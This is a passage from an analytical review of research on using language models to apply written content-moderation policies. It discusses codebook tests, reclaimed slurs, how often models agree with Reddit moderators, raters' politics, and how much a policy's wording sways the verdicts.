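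The paper is an argument and contains no measurements, but researchers can test the claim that training fills the gaps. If it is true, a model should tend to follow the ordinary meaning of a term even when the supplied definition differs.

### Definitions against ordinary meanings

Political scientists have run this test because they face a similar problem. They sort news reports and party manifestos into categories using codebooks, which define each category much as a moderation policy defines a violation. These definitions often differ from everyday usage. One American project counts a rally in support of a politician as a protest, while another coding scheme excludes it. A model that applies the same general definition of a protest under both schemes will misclassify these rallies under one of them.

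Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, gave small models three political codebooks and altered the text to expose this kind of reliance. They replaced meaningful labels such as "riot" with "LABEL_1", and shuffled the labels so that each appeared with another category's definition. They also made an exception to a category for any document that discussed an elephant. To pass this last test, a model had to classify the document correctly with and without the exception, and with and without the elephant.

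The models did poorly on the elephant test, and their accuracy fell when the labels became meaningless or misleading. In one comparison, a model did better with the labels alone than with the labels and their definitions. It also labelled a sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook's entry on welfare excludes education.

These models had 7 to 12 billion weights and are now about two years old. Halterman and Keith also found that further training on human-labelled examples helped a great deal. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, it raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 0.53 to 0.82.

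In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) investigated what such training improves. They reassigned the definitions in the same three codebooks and checked whether each answer matched the new definition or the original label. On protest news, Mistral-7B followed the new definition in 11% of cases and kept the original label in 56%. On a smaller sample, Llama-3.3-70B, a model about ten times larger, followed the new definition in about a quarter of cases and kept the original label in 57%.

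Training on human labels made the models keep the original labels more often in all six combinations of model and codebook, but it did not reliably make them follow the supplied definitions. They had become better at reproducing past decisions. Meta's models also learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, so a high score on old cases would not show that they would apply a change to the policy.

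Swapping labels is an odd test, however, because a person whose codebook defined "riot" as an assassination might reasonably suspect a mistake. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* and warn that parts of their prompts still used the original names, so the models received conflicting guidance. Mishra and colleagues add that moving whole definitions around does not test whether a model can learn a new boundary for a category. A platform that narrows its rule on exclusion needs the model to learn such a boundary.

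Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, came closer to testing that. They gave nine models posts from five collections, including tweets, news comments and chat from online games. Each collection had its own definition of toxic or hateful content. The models first judged the posts knowing only the name of the task. Adding definitions or examples then corrected only 35% of their errors, and 21% of the errors in which a model had reported more than 90% confidence.

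The researchers also asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words. Models whose explanations resembled a collection's definition tended to be more accurate on that collection, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between collections. This supports the critics because it suggests a written policy works best when it matches a concept the model already has.

Other results from the same study count against them. Narrow definitions, which covered only attacks on people's identity, lowered the share of posts that the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad definitions raised it by 9 to 13, so the models were clearly using the supplied text. But their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was the right one for the collection or came from another collection. A platform therefore cannot rely on low confidence to show that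 its prompt defines the wrong thing.

More recent models respond more strongly to a changed policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged records of AI agents' actions. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one, such as from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe. The researchers deliberately sampled many borderline cases, so the figures would probably be lower on ordinary material. None of the items were users' posts.

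Even so, a model that ignored its policy could not produce this pattern, so the claim that models only appear to read the rules looks wrong for current systems. The pattern does not refute the claim about gaps, because a lower threshold is an explicit instruction and open texture concerns cases where the policy gives none.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a hard case for written rules. The same word can insult a group or express solidarity within it, and a ban on hate speech often does not say how to tell the two apart. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) call written policies "inherently underspecified" and test how models handle what those policies leave open.

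The study compared four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) with four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2). An older toxicity classifier, Perspective API, was the baseline. The test set had 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, women and gay men. At least five members of the targeted community had labelled each post.

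The systems agreed poorly with the communities' majority labels. Cohen's kappa, where zero means agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the systems, and nearly every system scored below zero on the anti-Black slur. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems were more accurate than that, and only after receiving extra instructions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots.

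The extra instructions, which Chance and Chang call steering, defined reclaimed and derogatory use. Steering raised F1 on reclaimed posts by 0.11 to 0.27 in four systems and lowered it in Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang could not steer LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, because the prompt could not change the categories these systems apply.

ShieldGemma improved after Chance and Chang added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed use is not a violation. The probability it assigned to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang regard this as a general loosening that did not help the model tell the two uses apart. But the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so the model did distinguish between them to some extent.

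Steering changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts. After steering, the models used the vocabulary of the supplied definitions in their explanations, whichever verdict they gave. For example, "reclamatory" was not among the characteristic terms before steering, but afterwards it was the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the anti-Black slur was derogatory. An auditor would see the policy's language and might conclude that the policy had decided the case. The shared vocabulary doesn't prove that the reasoning was empty, since anyone explaining why a use was *not* reclamatory would need the word too.

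The audit's design makes it harder to isolate the effect of the definitions. Community members labelled each post assuming that its author belonged to the community, but only the steered prompt, not the basic one, stated this assumption. Some of the initial disagreement may therefore come from leaving it out, and some of the improvement from adding it. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

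Chance and Chang conclude that whether a reclaimed post stays up depends less on a platform's stated policy than on which moderation system it bought. The wide spread of results fits that conclusion, but the systems also came with different policies of their own.

### Three judges and one document

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same policy, the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec. This public document sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each model judged whether chatbot responses complied with it. The task has the same form as policy-as-prompt, with a chatbot's response in place of a user's post.

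Claude flagged 48% of the 5,000 responses as problematic, and the other two models flagged about 36% each. Each pair of models agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42, usually described as moderate agreement.

In one case, a parent asked a chatbot for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it wrote one. According to o3, the response complied because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. Whether a duty to be factual covers omissions is the same kind of question as whether a bicycle is a vehicle. The researchers checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the document rather than oversights. None of the three models was always the strictest.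 For example, o3 objected that a response about how banks assess loans lacked a disclaimer, while Claude did not.

The researchers had generated the requests to force trade-offs between two values, so the models would presumably agree more often on everyday material. The Model Spec's broad principles also leave more to interpretation than a detailed moderation rule does. But contested political posts often involve a trade-off too, such as between protecting a group and leaving room for an argument about policy. A platform that changed models could change how its policy is applied to these posts without changing the policy's text.

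### How far the replies reach

Defenders of policy-as-prompt answer that people also use their own judgment where written rules are unclear. Members of Meta's Oversight Board disagreed about how to apply the same rule to a German post. In the protest data that Mishra and colleagues used, 40 texts appeared more than once with conflicting human labels.

Chakrabarti and colleagues add that large platforms mostly don't allow frontline reviewers to use discretion. Platforms write frontline policies as black-and-white rules and send only a tiny fraction of cases to staff who can consider a rule's purpose. If so, Neumann and colleagues are comparing models with a kind of deliberation that most posts never received. The CoPE paper's two lead authors work for Zentropi, which has an interest in this comparison, but their description is plausible given the number of posts on a large platform.

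This reply answers most of the evidence from the Model Spec and some of the evidence from the slur audit. Neither study shows that people given the same text and the same items would agree with one another more often, and Chance and Chang acknowledge that their annotators did not fully agree. The reply also weakens the argument about deliberation on large platforms, as long as experts keep discussing the difficult posts. It weakens that argument less for volunteer communities, where the people who apply the rules also write them.

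But the reply does not apply when the policy settles a case and the model still gets it wrong. The elephant exception was clear, and so were the deletions of whole rules that Li, Zhao and Xiao tested. A moderator who ignored either would be making a mistake. It is unclear how often people would make such mistakes because, as He and colleagues note, they did not test human coders on the same changes.

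Defenders also argue that platforms can narrow the gaps with definitions, examples and precedents. He and colleagues found good evidence that the first two help. Their codebook treats announcing a hunger strike as a threat, holding one as a protest and ending one as a concession, distinctions that a model is unlikely to infer from the category names. Four small models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.46 with the names alone and 0.63 with definitions, worked examples and notes on commonly confused categories. A platform could likewise state that visa sanctions against a country count as immigration policy, which would settle the case above. It would need to choose its additions carefully, since Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detail to a policy left at least 95% of verdicts on random Bluesky posts unchanged.

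Labelled examples can influence a model's decisions more than written definitions do. For each new text, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the most similar labelled texts and put them in the prompt. In one test they reassigned every definition but left the old labels on the retrieved texts, and Mistral-7B's average F1 under the new definitions was about 0.02. When they relabelled the same texts to match the new definitions, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the codebook. This largely addresses the finding that models keep applying a label's original meaning. A platform that edits its policy but keeps its old labelled examples may therefore see little change in the model's decisions.

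However, most of the improvement came from the precedents. On two of the three codebooks, choosing the most common label among the retrieved texts, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. Deciding cases by their resemblance to earlier ones is a respectable way to handle open texture, but it requires the earlier decisions to agree. The closest precedents for "Send them all back" would probably include banned calls to expel a whole nationality and permitted calls to enforce asylum rulings. Mishra and colleagues found that the language model added most to the simple count when the retrieved labels were closely divided, so the verdict on posts like this one would still depend heavily on the model.

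## How far models agree with human moderators

Researchers have compared the decisions of language models and human moderators on many thousands of posts, mostly from Reddit. Models agree with moderators only modestly on ordinary cases, and hardly more than chance on posts that moderators dispute among themselves. Some of this disagreement would remain even if models never misread a rule, because a model cannot agree with both sides when moderators disagree.

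### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a moderator and a model judge the same 1,000 posts, with these invented results:

| | Model flags | Model allows |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator flags | 60 | 40 |
| Moderator allows | 40 | 860 |

They agree on 920 posts, or 92%. But each of them flags only 100 posts, a tenth of the total. If both had picked their 100 at random, they would still both flag about 1% of the posts (0.1 × 0.1) and both allow about 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone would therefore produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the two raters get from there towards perfect agreement:

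kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Raw agreement is misleadingly high when violations are rare, because most of it concerns posts that nobody would consider removing. In the example, 140 posts were flagged by at least one of the two, but only 60 were flagged by both.

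Kappa also depends on the share of posts that break the rules. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of permitted posts, and their errors are unrelated. If half the posts break the rules, the raters agree on 79% of posts and kappa is 0.58. If only 5% do, the same raters agree on 89% of posts, but kappa falls to 0.33. A kappa from a test set with a high share of violations therefore can't be compared directly with one from a random sample of posts.

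### Disputes in Reddit's moderation logs

Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Some subreddits publish a log of their moderators' actions. For *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected 4.3 million removals and approvals from the logs of 24 subreddits over five years. Most of these subreddits discuss politics or other controversial subjects, including r/moderatepolitics, r/socialism and r/conspiracy. The researchers discarded decisions made after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 because language models might have influenced them.

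Disputed cases, in which two or more moderators took opposite actions on the same post, accounted for 13.54% of the actions. The share involving disagreement between people is smaller, because the researchers counted bots as moderators. Many subreddits use AutoModerator, a tool that removes comments containing listed words. It removed one comment containing "entrenched" because a community's filter for transgender topics included the letters "tren". When Alipour and colleagues sorted disputed cases by who acted first and last, 87% began with a bot and ended with a human, usually a person restoring what a bot had removed. They also report that cases involving only humans made up over half of the disputed total. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how often people disagreed with each other.

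To test language models, the researchers drew 1,000 cases from each subreddit, 24,000 in all. Half were disputed, and half of each kind had ended in removal. Each model received the subreddit's name, description and rules together with the comment, and had to approve or remove it. The last action in the log counted as the right answer. The scores below are macro-F1:

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed among humans | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, bot involved |
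|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Random answers would score about 0.5, so even the best models did no better than chance on disputes between people. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33, which suggests that GPT-5 Mini and Llama 8B gave one verdict far more often than the other. Disputes involving a bot were much easier, presumably because a crude keyword filter had made the mistake and the comment was plainly harmless.

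Disagreement between moderators could explain Llama 70B's drop from 0.61 to 0.51, but not why the model reached only 0.61 on cases that no moderator had contested. Part of the reason may be that the comment alone often didn't determine the outcome. Almost 40% of comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole discussion under review, and removing a discussion also removes the blameless comments in it. The researchers left these cases out of their analysis of moderators' reasons, but they don't mention leaving them out of the test. One removed comment, which begins "Glad to see we're on our way back up!", doesn't seem to break any rule.

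A case may go undisputed because nobody checked the first decision, rather than because the case was clear. That would explain why models did as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot as on disputes between people.

### What made agreement likelier

Alipour and colleagues then looked for features of a disputed case that made Llama 70B more likely to match a given human moderator's action. The strongest was the clarity of the text. To measure it, they trained an older classifier on the comments and recorded how much reading a comment raised the probability that the classifier gave to the final action:

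clarity = log₂ p(action given the text) − log₂ p(action)

Suppose half of all cases end in removal. If the classifier gives a removed comment a 0.8 probability of removal, the comment's clarity is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5, or about 0.68. At a probability of 0.1, its clarity is about −2.3, which is negative because the classifier, after reading the text, rated the actual decision as less likely than the 0.5 base rate. The comment about being on the way back up scored −2.4.

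In the study's baseline case, Llama 70B matched a moderator's removal about 53% of the time. For a comment two standard deviations clearer than average, the estimate rises to about 65%. The model agreed slightly more often with experienced moderators (56%), and less often with approvals than with removals (49% against 53%). The baseline typically ranged from 46% to 60% across communities. When the data contain both sides of a dispute, the model must match one moderator and disagree with the other, which pulls these figures towards 50%.

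Political subject matter did not lower agreement. Estimated agreement was about 58% for comments on general topics such as politics, current events and finance. For low-effort and borderline comments, a group that includes personal attacks, agreement was not reliably above the baseline. Trolling was also overrepresented among the cases moderators disputed, making up almost 10% of those with a stated reason but only 5% of undisputed ones. Whether someone is trolling depends on intent, which is seldom clear from a single comment.

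The researchers conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder and that more capable models may not help much. Their evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. The clarity measure uses only the comment's text, so a comment may score low because the answer was elsewhere in the thread, where a model with more context could find it. All six models are also out of date, and Gemini Flash and GPT-5 Mini were budget versions even when new.

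Treating the last logged action as the correct decision is a more serious limitation. One comment in the data is a rhyme about Seth Rich, a Democratic Party employee whose 2016 murder became the subject of conspiracy theories. It blames a woman for the murder and predicts that she will be hanged. A bot and a human moderator took opposite actions, and the log ends with an approval, so a model that removed the comment as a threat would be marked wrong. The final decision is somewhat informative, since moderators who reversed a colleague had on average 51 days more experience, but that's a small advantage in a group where some had moderated for years.

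### Giving models the community's rules

Earlier tests on Reddit used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave it the rules of 95 subreddits and, for each, 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 they had left up. In the median community it was right 64% of the time. Its precision was 83%, but it caught only 40% of the removed comments. In *LLM-Mod* (2024), GPT-3.5 correctly passed 92.3% of 600 permitted posts and caught 43.1% of 144 violations. Researchers or ChatGPT had written 108 of the violations, so the test mostly measured agreement with the researchers' own reading of the rules.

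GPT-3.5's leniency here is surprising. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which GPT-3.5 labelled too many messages as abusive. Both findings can be true, because subreddits also ban much that isn't abusive, such as speculation or homework questions. A model guided by a general sense of what is offensive would remove too many rude comments and miss most comments that break other rules.

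Kumar and colleagues tested on equal numbers of rule-breaking and permitted comments, which also makes the precision look better than it would be in use. A model with 83% precision and 40% recall on such a mix wrongly flags about 8% of permitted comments. If only 2.7% of comments broke the rules, as in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of Bluesky posts, nearly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

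A harder and more recent test produced similar results with a much stronger model. For *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected 13,371 comments from 1,989 subreddits where a moderator had replied to the comment by citing a rule. They paired each with a comment from the same discussion that had drawn no such reply. The model saw the community's full rules and had to name the rule a comment broke or answer that it broke none. GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, was right 57.7% of the time, while always answering "No rules broken" would score 50%. It named the correct rule for 43% of the violations and wrongly flagged 28% of the other comments.

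Missing context explains little of the disagreement with moderators. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment and the rules, and adding the discussion, the original post and labels showing who was speaking raised its score by less than three points. The type of rule mattered far more. The model scored 69% on civility rules, but only 44% on relevance and 43% on low effort. The civility score is mildly encouraging for political speech, where many disputes concern insults and hostility, although the collection probably under-represents the worst posts because moderators often remove those without comment.

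Some of the errors would not have affected what users saw. In a thread about a hotel development in Santa Monica, one user told another that he must work for Dell, and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited the subreddit's rule against calling people paid shills and GPT-5.2 chose the rule on respecting other users, but a platform would have removed the comment under either rule. Some of the answers treated as correct are also doubtful. Kachwala and colleagues matched comments from 2005 to 2023 with the rules in force in November 2025, and a comment with no moderator's reply may be one that no moderator saw.

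Showing a model how moderators had decided similar cases raised agreement more than the extra context did. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev, a model that reads written instructions but returns only a choice and its probabilities. In PluRule's six largest communities, which include r/israelpalestine, Jev chose the right outcome in 52.7% of cases when given only the rules and in 65.1% when also given five similar past decisions. On sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy, the same addition raised exact matches from 29.4% to 51.6%. Accuracy in judging whether a sentence broke the policy at all rose less, from 71.2% to 76.6%.

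Moderators' decisions follow patterns that their written rules leave out, and a model can learn these patterns from examples. Doing so improves its agreement with the moderators, whether or not their past decisions were fair.

A human moderator who isn't sure can also look for more information or ask a colleague, but models are poor at recognising when they need to do so. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested models, including frontier ones, on 2,166 expert-reviewed cases combining images and text. The models often noticed the relevant evidence but struggled to judge whether it was enough for a decision. Jev's stated confidence was a useful guide to whether its verdicts were right in some settings but not in others. On a set of Bluesky posts, Jev was at least 80% confident about 72% of its verdicts, and 94% of those were right. On PluRule's main test, with past decisions supplied, it was that confident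 about 41% of its verdicts, and only 68% of those were right.

### Users, software and professionals

The Reddit studies treat moderators as a single authority. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared three kinds of judge on the same ten comments from AOL's news site. OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections, supplied its AI system's initial decision and a professional moderator's final decision on each comment. It also asked 863 registered users what they would do, without showing them either decision.

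The professionals blocked five of the ten comments, the AI system blocked three, and users chose to block in 34% of their decisions. Users agreed with the AI system 65% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19 because both usually chose to publish. Users agreed with the professionals 54% of the time (kappa 0.09). The AI system and the professionals agreed on six of the ten comments (kappa 0.2) and disagreed on both comments in the hate speech category.

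Ten comments are too few for a reliable estimate. OpenWeb's system combines several tools, including Google's Perspective classifier, and here it sorted comments provisionally before human review. The study doesn't show that the system applies a written policy in a prompt. Because only one professional judged each comment, the study also can't show whether a second would have agreed.

In 35% of their decisions to publish, the users' reason was that the comment was toxic but not bad enough to remove. These users may have read the comment as the professional did and disagreed only about how bad a comment must be to be removed. A model can disagree with a moderator in the same way. If it does so consistently, changing the platform's threshold for action may bring the two closer without changing how the model reads posts.

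### How raters' politics shape the labels

People's views on where to draw that line vary with their politics. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post calling for the punishment of "filthy animals". The researchers based the wording on an example violation in X's guidelines and told participants that the post attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Even so, support for removing the post or suspending its author ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France.

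In eight of the ten countries, people on the right were less likely than people on the left to want the post or its author removed. The gap between the two ends of the spectrum ranged from 14 percentage points in France to 24 in the United Kingdom. There was no clear difference in South Africa or Slovakia. Views on free speech were a more consistent predictor. In every country, people who put free speech ahead of preventing harm were less willing to remove the post, by 11 to 30 points.

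Conservative raters can be more lenient than liberal raters on some posts and stricter on others. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts. Some expressed hostility to Black people without using slurs, such as one asking why there was no white history month. More conservative raters found these posts less racist (a correlation of −0.44), but they found harmless posts written in African American English more offensive than liberal raters did. A model trained on one group's labels would therefore be stricter on some posts and more lenient on others than a model trained on the other group's, and adjusting its threshold could not correct both differences. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, the associations between raters' characteristics and their ratings of anti-Black posts were weaker, and the association with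 political leaning was not significant.

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) compared nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments about videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.22 and 0.27. About 17.5% of the comments were flagged by only one of the nine, so whether such a comment stayed up would depend on which classifier a platform used. These were older classifiers trained on different definitions of offence, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

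About 20 people then judged each of 2,310 comments, with at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents per comment. The researchers deliberately included many comments on which the classifiers had disagreed. Democrats and independents agreed most closely, with a kappa of 0.43. Every pair of political groups agreed more closely than any group did with any classifier, so political differences did not account for all of the disagreement between the classifiers and people.

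Recruitment alone can introduce a political slant. In the pilot for this study, 66% of the raters who signed up were Democrats and 23% were Republicans. If the researchers had treated the majority's view as correct, Democrats would have decided most of the labels, and a model could have matched those labels perfectly by learning what Democrats find offensive.

Participants in these three studies said what offended them, what seemed racist or what a platform should do, but none were asked to apply a written policy. A precise rule and some training should narrow their differences, though the Oversight Board's split over the German post suggests that some would probably remain. None of the studies measured how much trained moderators from different political parties still disagree, which we need to know to judge a model's score on political posts.

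### The ceiling on any score

Human disagreement limits how well any model can score. Suppose 70% of a platform's moderators would remove a certain kind of post and 30% would leave it up. If the answer key records the decision of one moderator picked at random, a model that always sides with the majority will match it 70% of the time. No model with the same information can do better on average. A second moderator picked at random would match the key only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

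The effect is small in an ordinary mix of posts. If 800 of 1,000 posts are clear to everyone and 200 are of this kind, the best possible model scores 94% and a second moderator about 92%. The model appears to make fewer mistakes than a person, although it has only learned which view is more common. Meta's claim that its models make fewer mistakes than humans could partly reflect this, depending on who labelled its test posts. On the 200 contested posts alone, the best possible score is 70%, which would look like failure to anyone expecting nearly 100%.

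The limit is even tighter for the disputed cases in *The Gray Area*, which the researchers chose because moderators had made conflicting decisions. The study counts the later decision as correct. Suppose one moderator removes "Send them all back" as a call to exclude people by national origin, and a colleague then restores it as criticism of immigration policy. A model that allows the post is scored as right, but it would be scored as wrong if the same two moderators had acted in the opposite order. In every dispute with one removal and one approval, the moderator who acted first scores zero. If both moderators had equally good arguments and chance determined who acted later, a competent model would score near 0.5.

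A model that guessed at random would score the same, though, so low agreement on disputed cases doesn't show that a model is sound either. Some of those cases probably had a right answer. For example, one moderator may have missed an exception in the rules and a colleague corrected the mistake. The slightly higher agreement with experienced moderators is consistent with this, but it could also mean that they removed more of the posts any reader would call abusive.

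To separate the model's errors from legitimate disagreement, several moderators would have to judge each disputed post independently and name the rule they applied. Moderation logs rarely contain such records. Of the 3.7 million comments in Alipour and colleagues' data, only 594,000 had a usable reason attached to any of the actions, and many of those reasons were no more specific than "high report count". Without better records, even the size of the disagreement is uncertain. Whether models should aim to agree with moderators is a separate question.

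## How much the wording of the policy changes the verdict

To test how much a policy's wording affects a model's verdicts, a platform can reword the policy without changing what it forbids, have the model apply both versions to the same posts, and count the verdicts that differ. The test compares the model only with itself, so it needs no answer key. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) reworded definitions of concepts such as protest and hate speech, and between 1.4% and 22.2% of labels changed, depending on the concept and the model. Accuracy scores can stay almost the same even when this many labels change.

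### Edits that keep the rule and edits that change it

Some edits to a rule clearly don't change which posts break it, such as adding a comma, turning a paragraph into bullet points or storing the text as JSON, a format for structured data. But replacing "national origin" with "immigration status" clearly changes the rule.

For many edits, it is harder to tell whether the policy's meaning has changed. In the running example, putting the permission to criticise immigration policy before the ban on calls for exclusion only reorders two sentences, but it would reverse the verdict on "Send them all back" for a reader who treats the second sentence as an exception to the first.

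Paraphrases can also change a rule by accident. In the experiment by Palla and colleagues at Spotify, the original hate policy covers requests that "incite violence or hatred". The longer paraphrase covers requests that "have the potential to incite or provoke" them, which is a broader ban. A model that flags more requests under the paraphrase is arguably reading it correctly. Some of the sensitivity to wording that researchers report may therefore be models responding to a real change in the policy.

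### Counting flips

The flip rate compares two wordings at a time. For a larger set of equivalent wordings, there are two natural ways to extend it:

average flip rate = the mean of the flip rates over all pairs of wordings

unstable share = the share of posts on which the wordings do not all give the same verdict

Suppose nine of ten wordings of a policy flag the post "Send them all back" and one allows it. The post counts as unstable because the wordings don't all give the same verdict, but the verdict differs in only 9 of the 45 pairs of wordings, or 20%. Adding wordings can raise the share of posts that count as unstable but can't lower it, so a share measured with twelve wordings isn't comparable with one measured with two.

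A flip rate also needs a baseline, because some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. If 3% of verdicts differ between two runs of the same prompt, a 4% flip rate between two wordings is weak evidence that wording matters.

The overall share of verdicts that change when a policy is reworded depends heavily on how many of the posts are contested. If a rewording flips the verdicts on 0.5% of 950 clear posts and 30% of 50 contested ones, it changes about 20 verdicts out of 1,000, or 2%. A platform could truthfully report that 2% even though the rewording changed 30% of its verdicts on contested posts.

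### The Spotify experiment

In February 2025, Palla and colleagues tested policy wording on 2,115 requests that users of a music service had written to create playlists. They assembled the requests with the service's moderators. The labels covered sixteen categories, and the study reports results for six: no violation, harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content and jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's restrictions). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received a description of each category and had to choose one. The software allowed only valid categories as answers, so unreadable output can't explain the results.

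One study rewrote a content policy in five styles and ran each version five times. One version had altered punctuation, one was structured with bullet points and sections, one was concise, one was verbose, and one used simple language for human annotators. Accuracy was highest with the structured version and lowest with the verbose one. Changing the file format from plain text to XML, YAML or JSON also affected accuracy.

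The repunctuated and concise versions scored almost the same, 0.7890 and 0.7897, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their accuracy differed within individual categories, and Palla and colleagues conclude that the two prompts gave different verdicts on the same requests. A five-point difference in accuracy on hate, for example, would mean that at least 5% of the hate requests received different verdicts. The true share could be much higher, because verdicts that changed from wrong to right would offset those that changed from right to wrong. The study shows that some verdicts changed, but it reports only accuracy by category, not how many verdicts changed.

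In a second test, the researchers started with short descriptions and added detail in stages. Average accuracy rose, although some categories gained more than others. The verbose policy, by contrast, had added words but no information, which may be why it did badly. The added detail also changed the rules. One version of the hate policy bans calls for violence, and a fuller one bans calls for "violence or exclusion", which could change the verdict on "Send them all back".

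Playlist requests are short and mostly unrelated to politics. The experiment shows that equivalent policies can produce different verdicts, but not how often this happens with arguments about immigration.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models or prompts give different verdicts on the same posts. Let *a* be the share of posts that only wording A gets right, and *b* the share that only wording B gets right. With two possible verdicts:

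accuracy of A − accuracy of B = a − b

flip rate = a + b

Two prompts that are each 79% accurate could disagree on anywhere from 0% of posts, if they make the same mistakes, to 42%, if their mistakes never overlap. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 33% (2 × 0.79 × 0.21). Real prompts probably disagree less than that, because a hard post tends to be hard under any wording. Since accuracy doesn't show how often two prompts disagree, a platform that compares them only by accuracy could change many users' outcomes without noticing.

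He and colleagues measured both accuracy and the share of labels that changed for their four small models, which sorted political news into fifteen categories. Reversing the order of the codebook's entries, without changing any definitions, changed 21.2% of the labels, although average accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5%. With fifteen categories, some of these changes would have been from one wrong label to another, which can't happen in a yes-or-no moderation task.

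The same problem affected older classifiers, whose verdicts depend on training instead of a prompt. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the classifier's final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. Across four collections of posts, 29% to 34% of posts got conflicting verdicts from the 35 versions, though any two versions disagreed on only 7% to 9% of posts on average. The 16 versions of a second classifier disagreed less.

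Some versions gave conflicting verdicts even on posts that human annotators had judged unanimously. Verdicts conflicted on 38% of statements about race, compared with 20% of misogynistic or misandrist ones.

Gomez and colleagues compare such a system to a judge who sometimes flips a coin, and nobody can tell which verdicts are arbitrary by examining one model alone. Finding them took dozens of training runs. Policy-as-prompt lets people check with much less computation, but it also makes the problem easier to cause, because an employee who tidies up the policy's punctuation may change verdicts without realising it.

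### Whether better models have solved it

Larger models seem to be less sensitive to wording. Alipour and colleagues tried eleven prompt templates on their Reddit cases before choosing one. The standard deviation of macro-F1 across the templates was about 0.073 for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and about 0.032 for one with 32 billion. The larger model also came from a newer generation, so size may not fully explain the difference. Some templates went beyond rephrasing by nudging the model towards one action or giving it a different role. A stable F1 score also doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, as the codebook test showed.

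Palla and colleagues also found that, across several providers, larger models were less sensitive to the policy's wording, though still affected by it. Even among the most capable models they tested, two versions of the policy with nearly equal average accuracy differed by about five points on hate.

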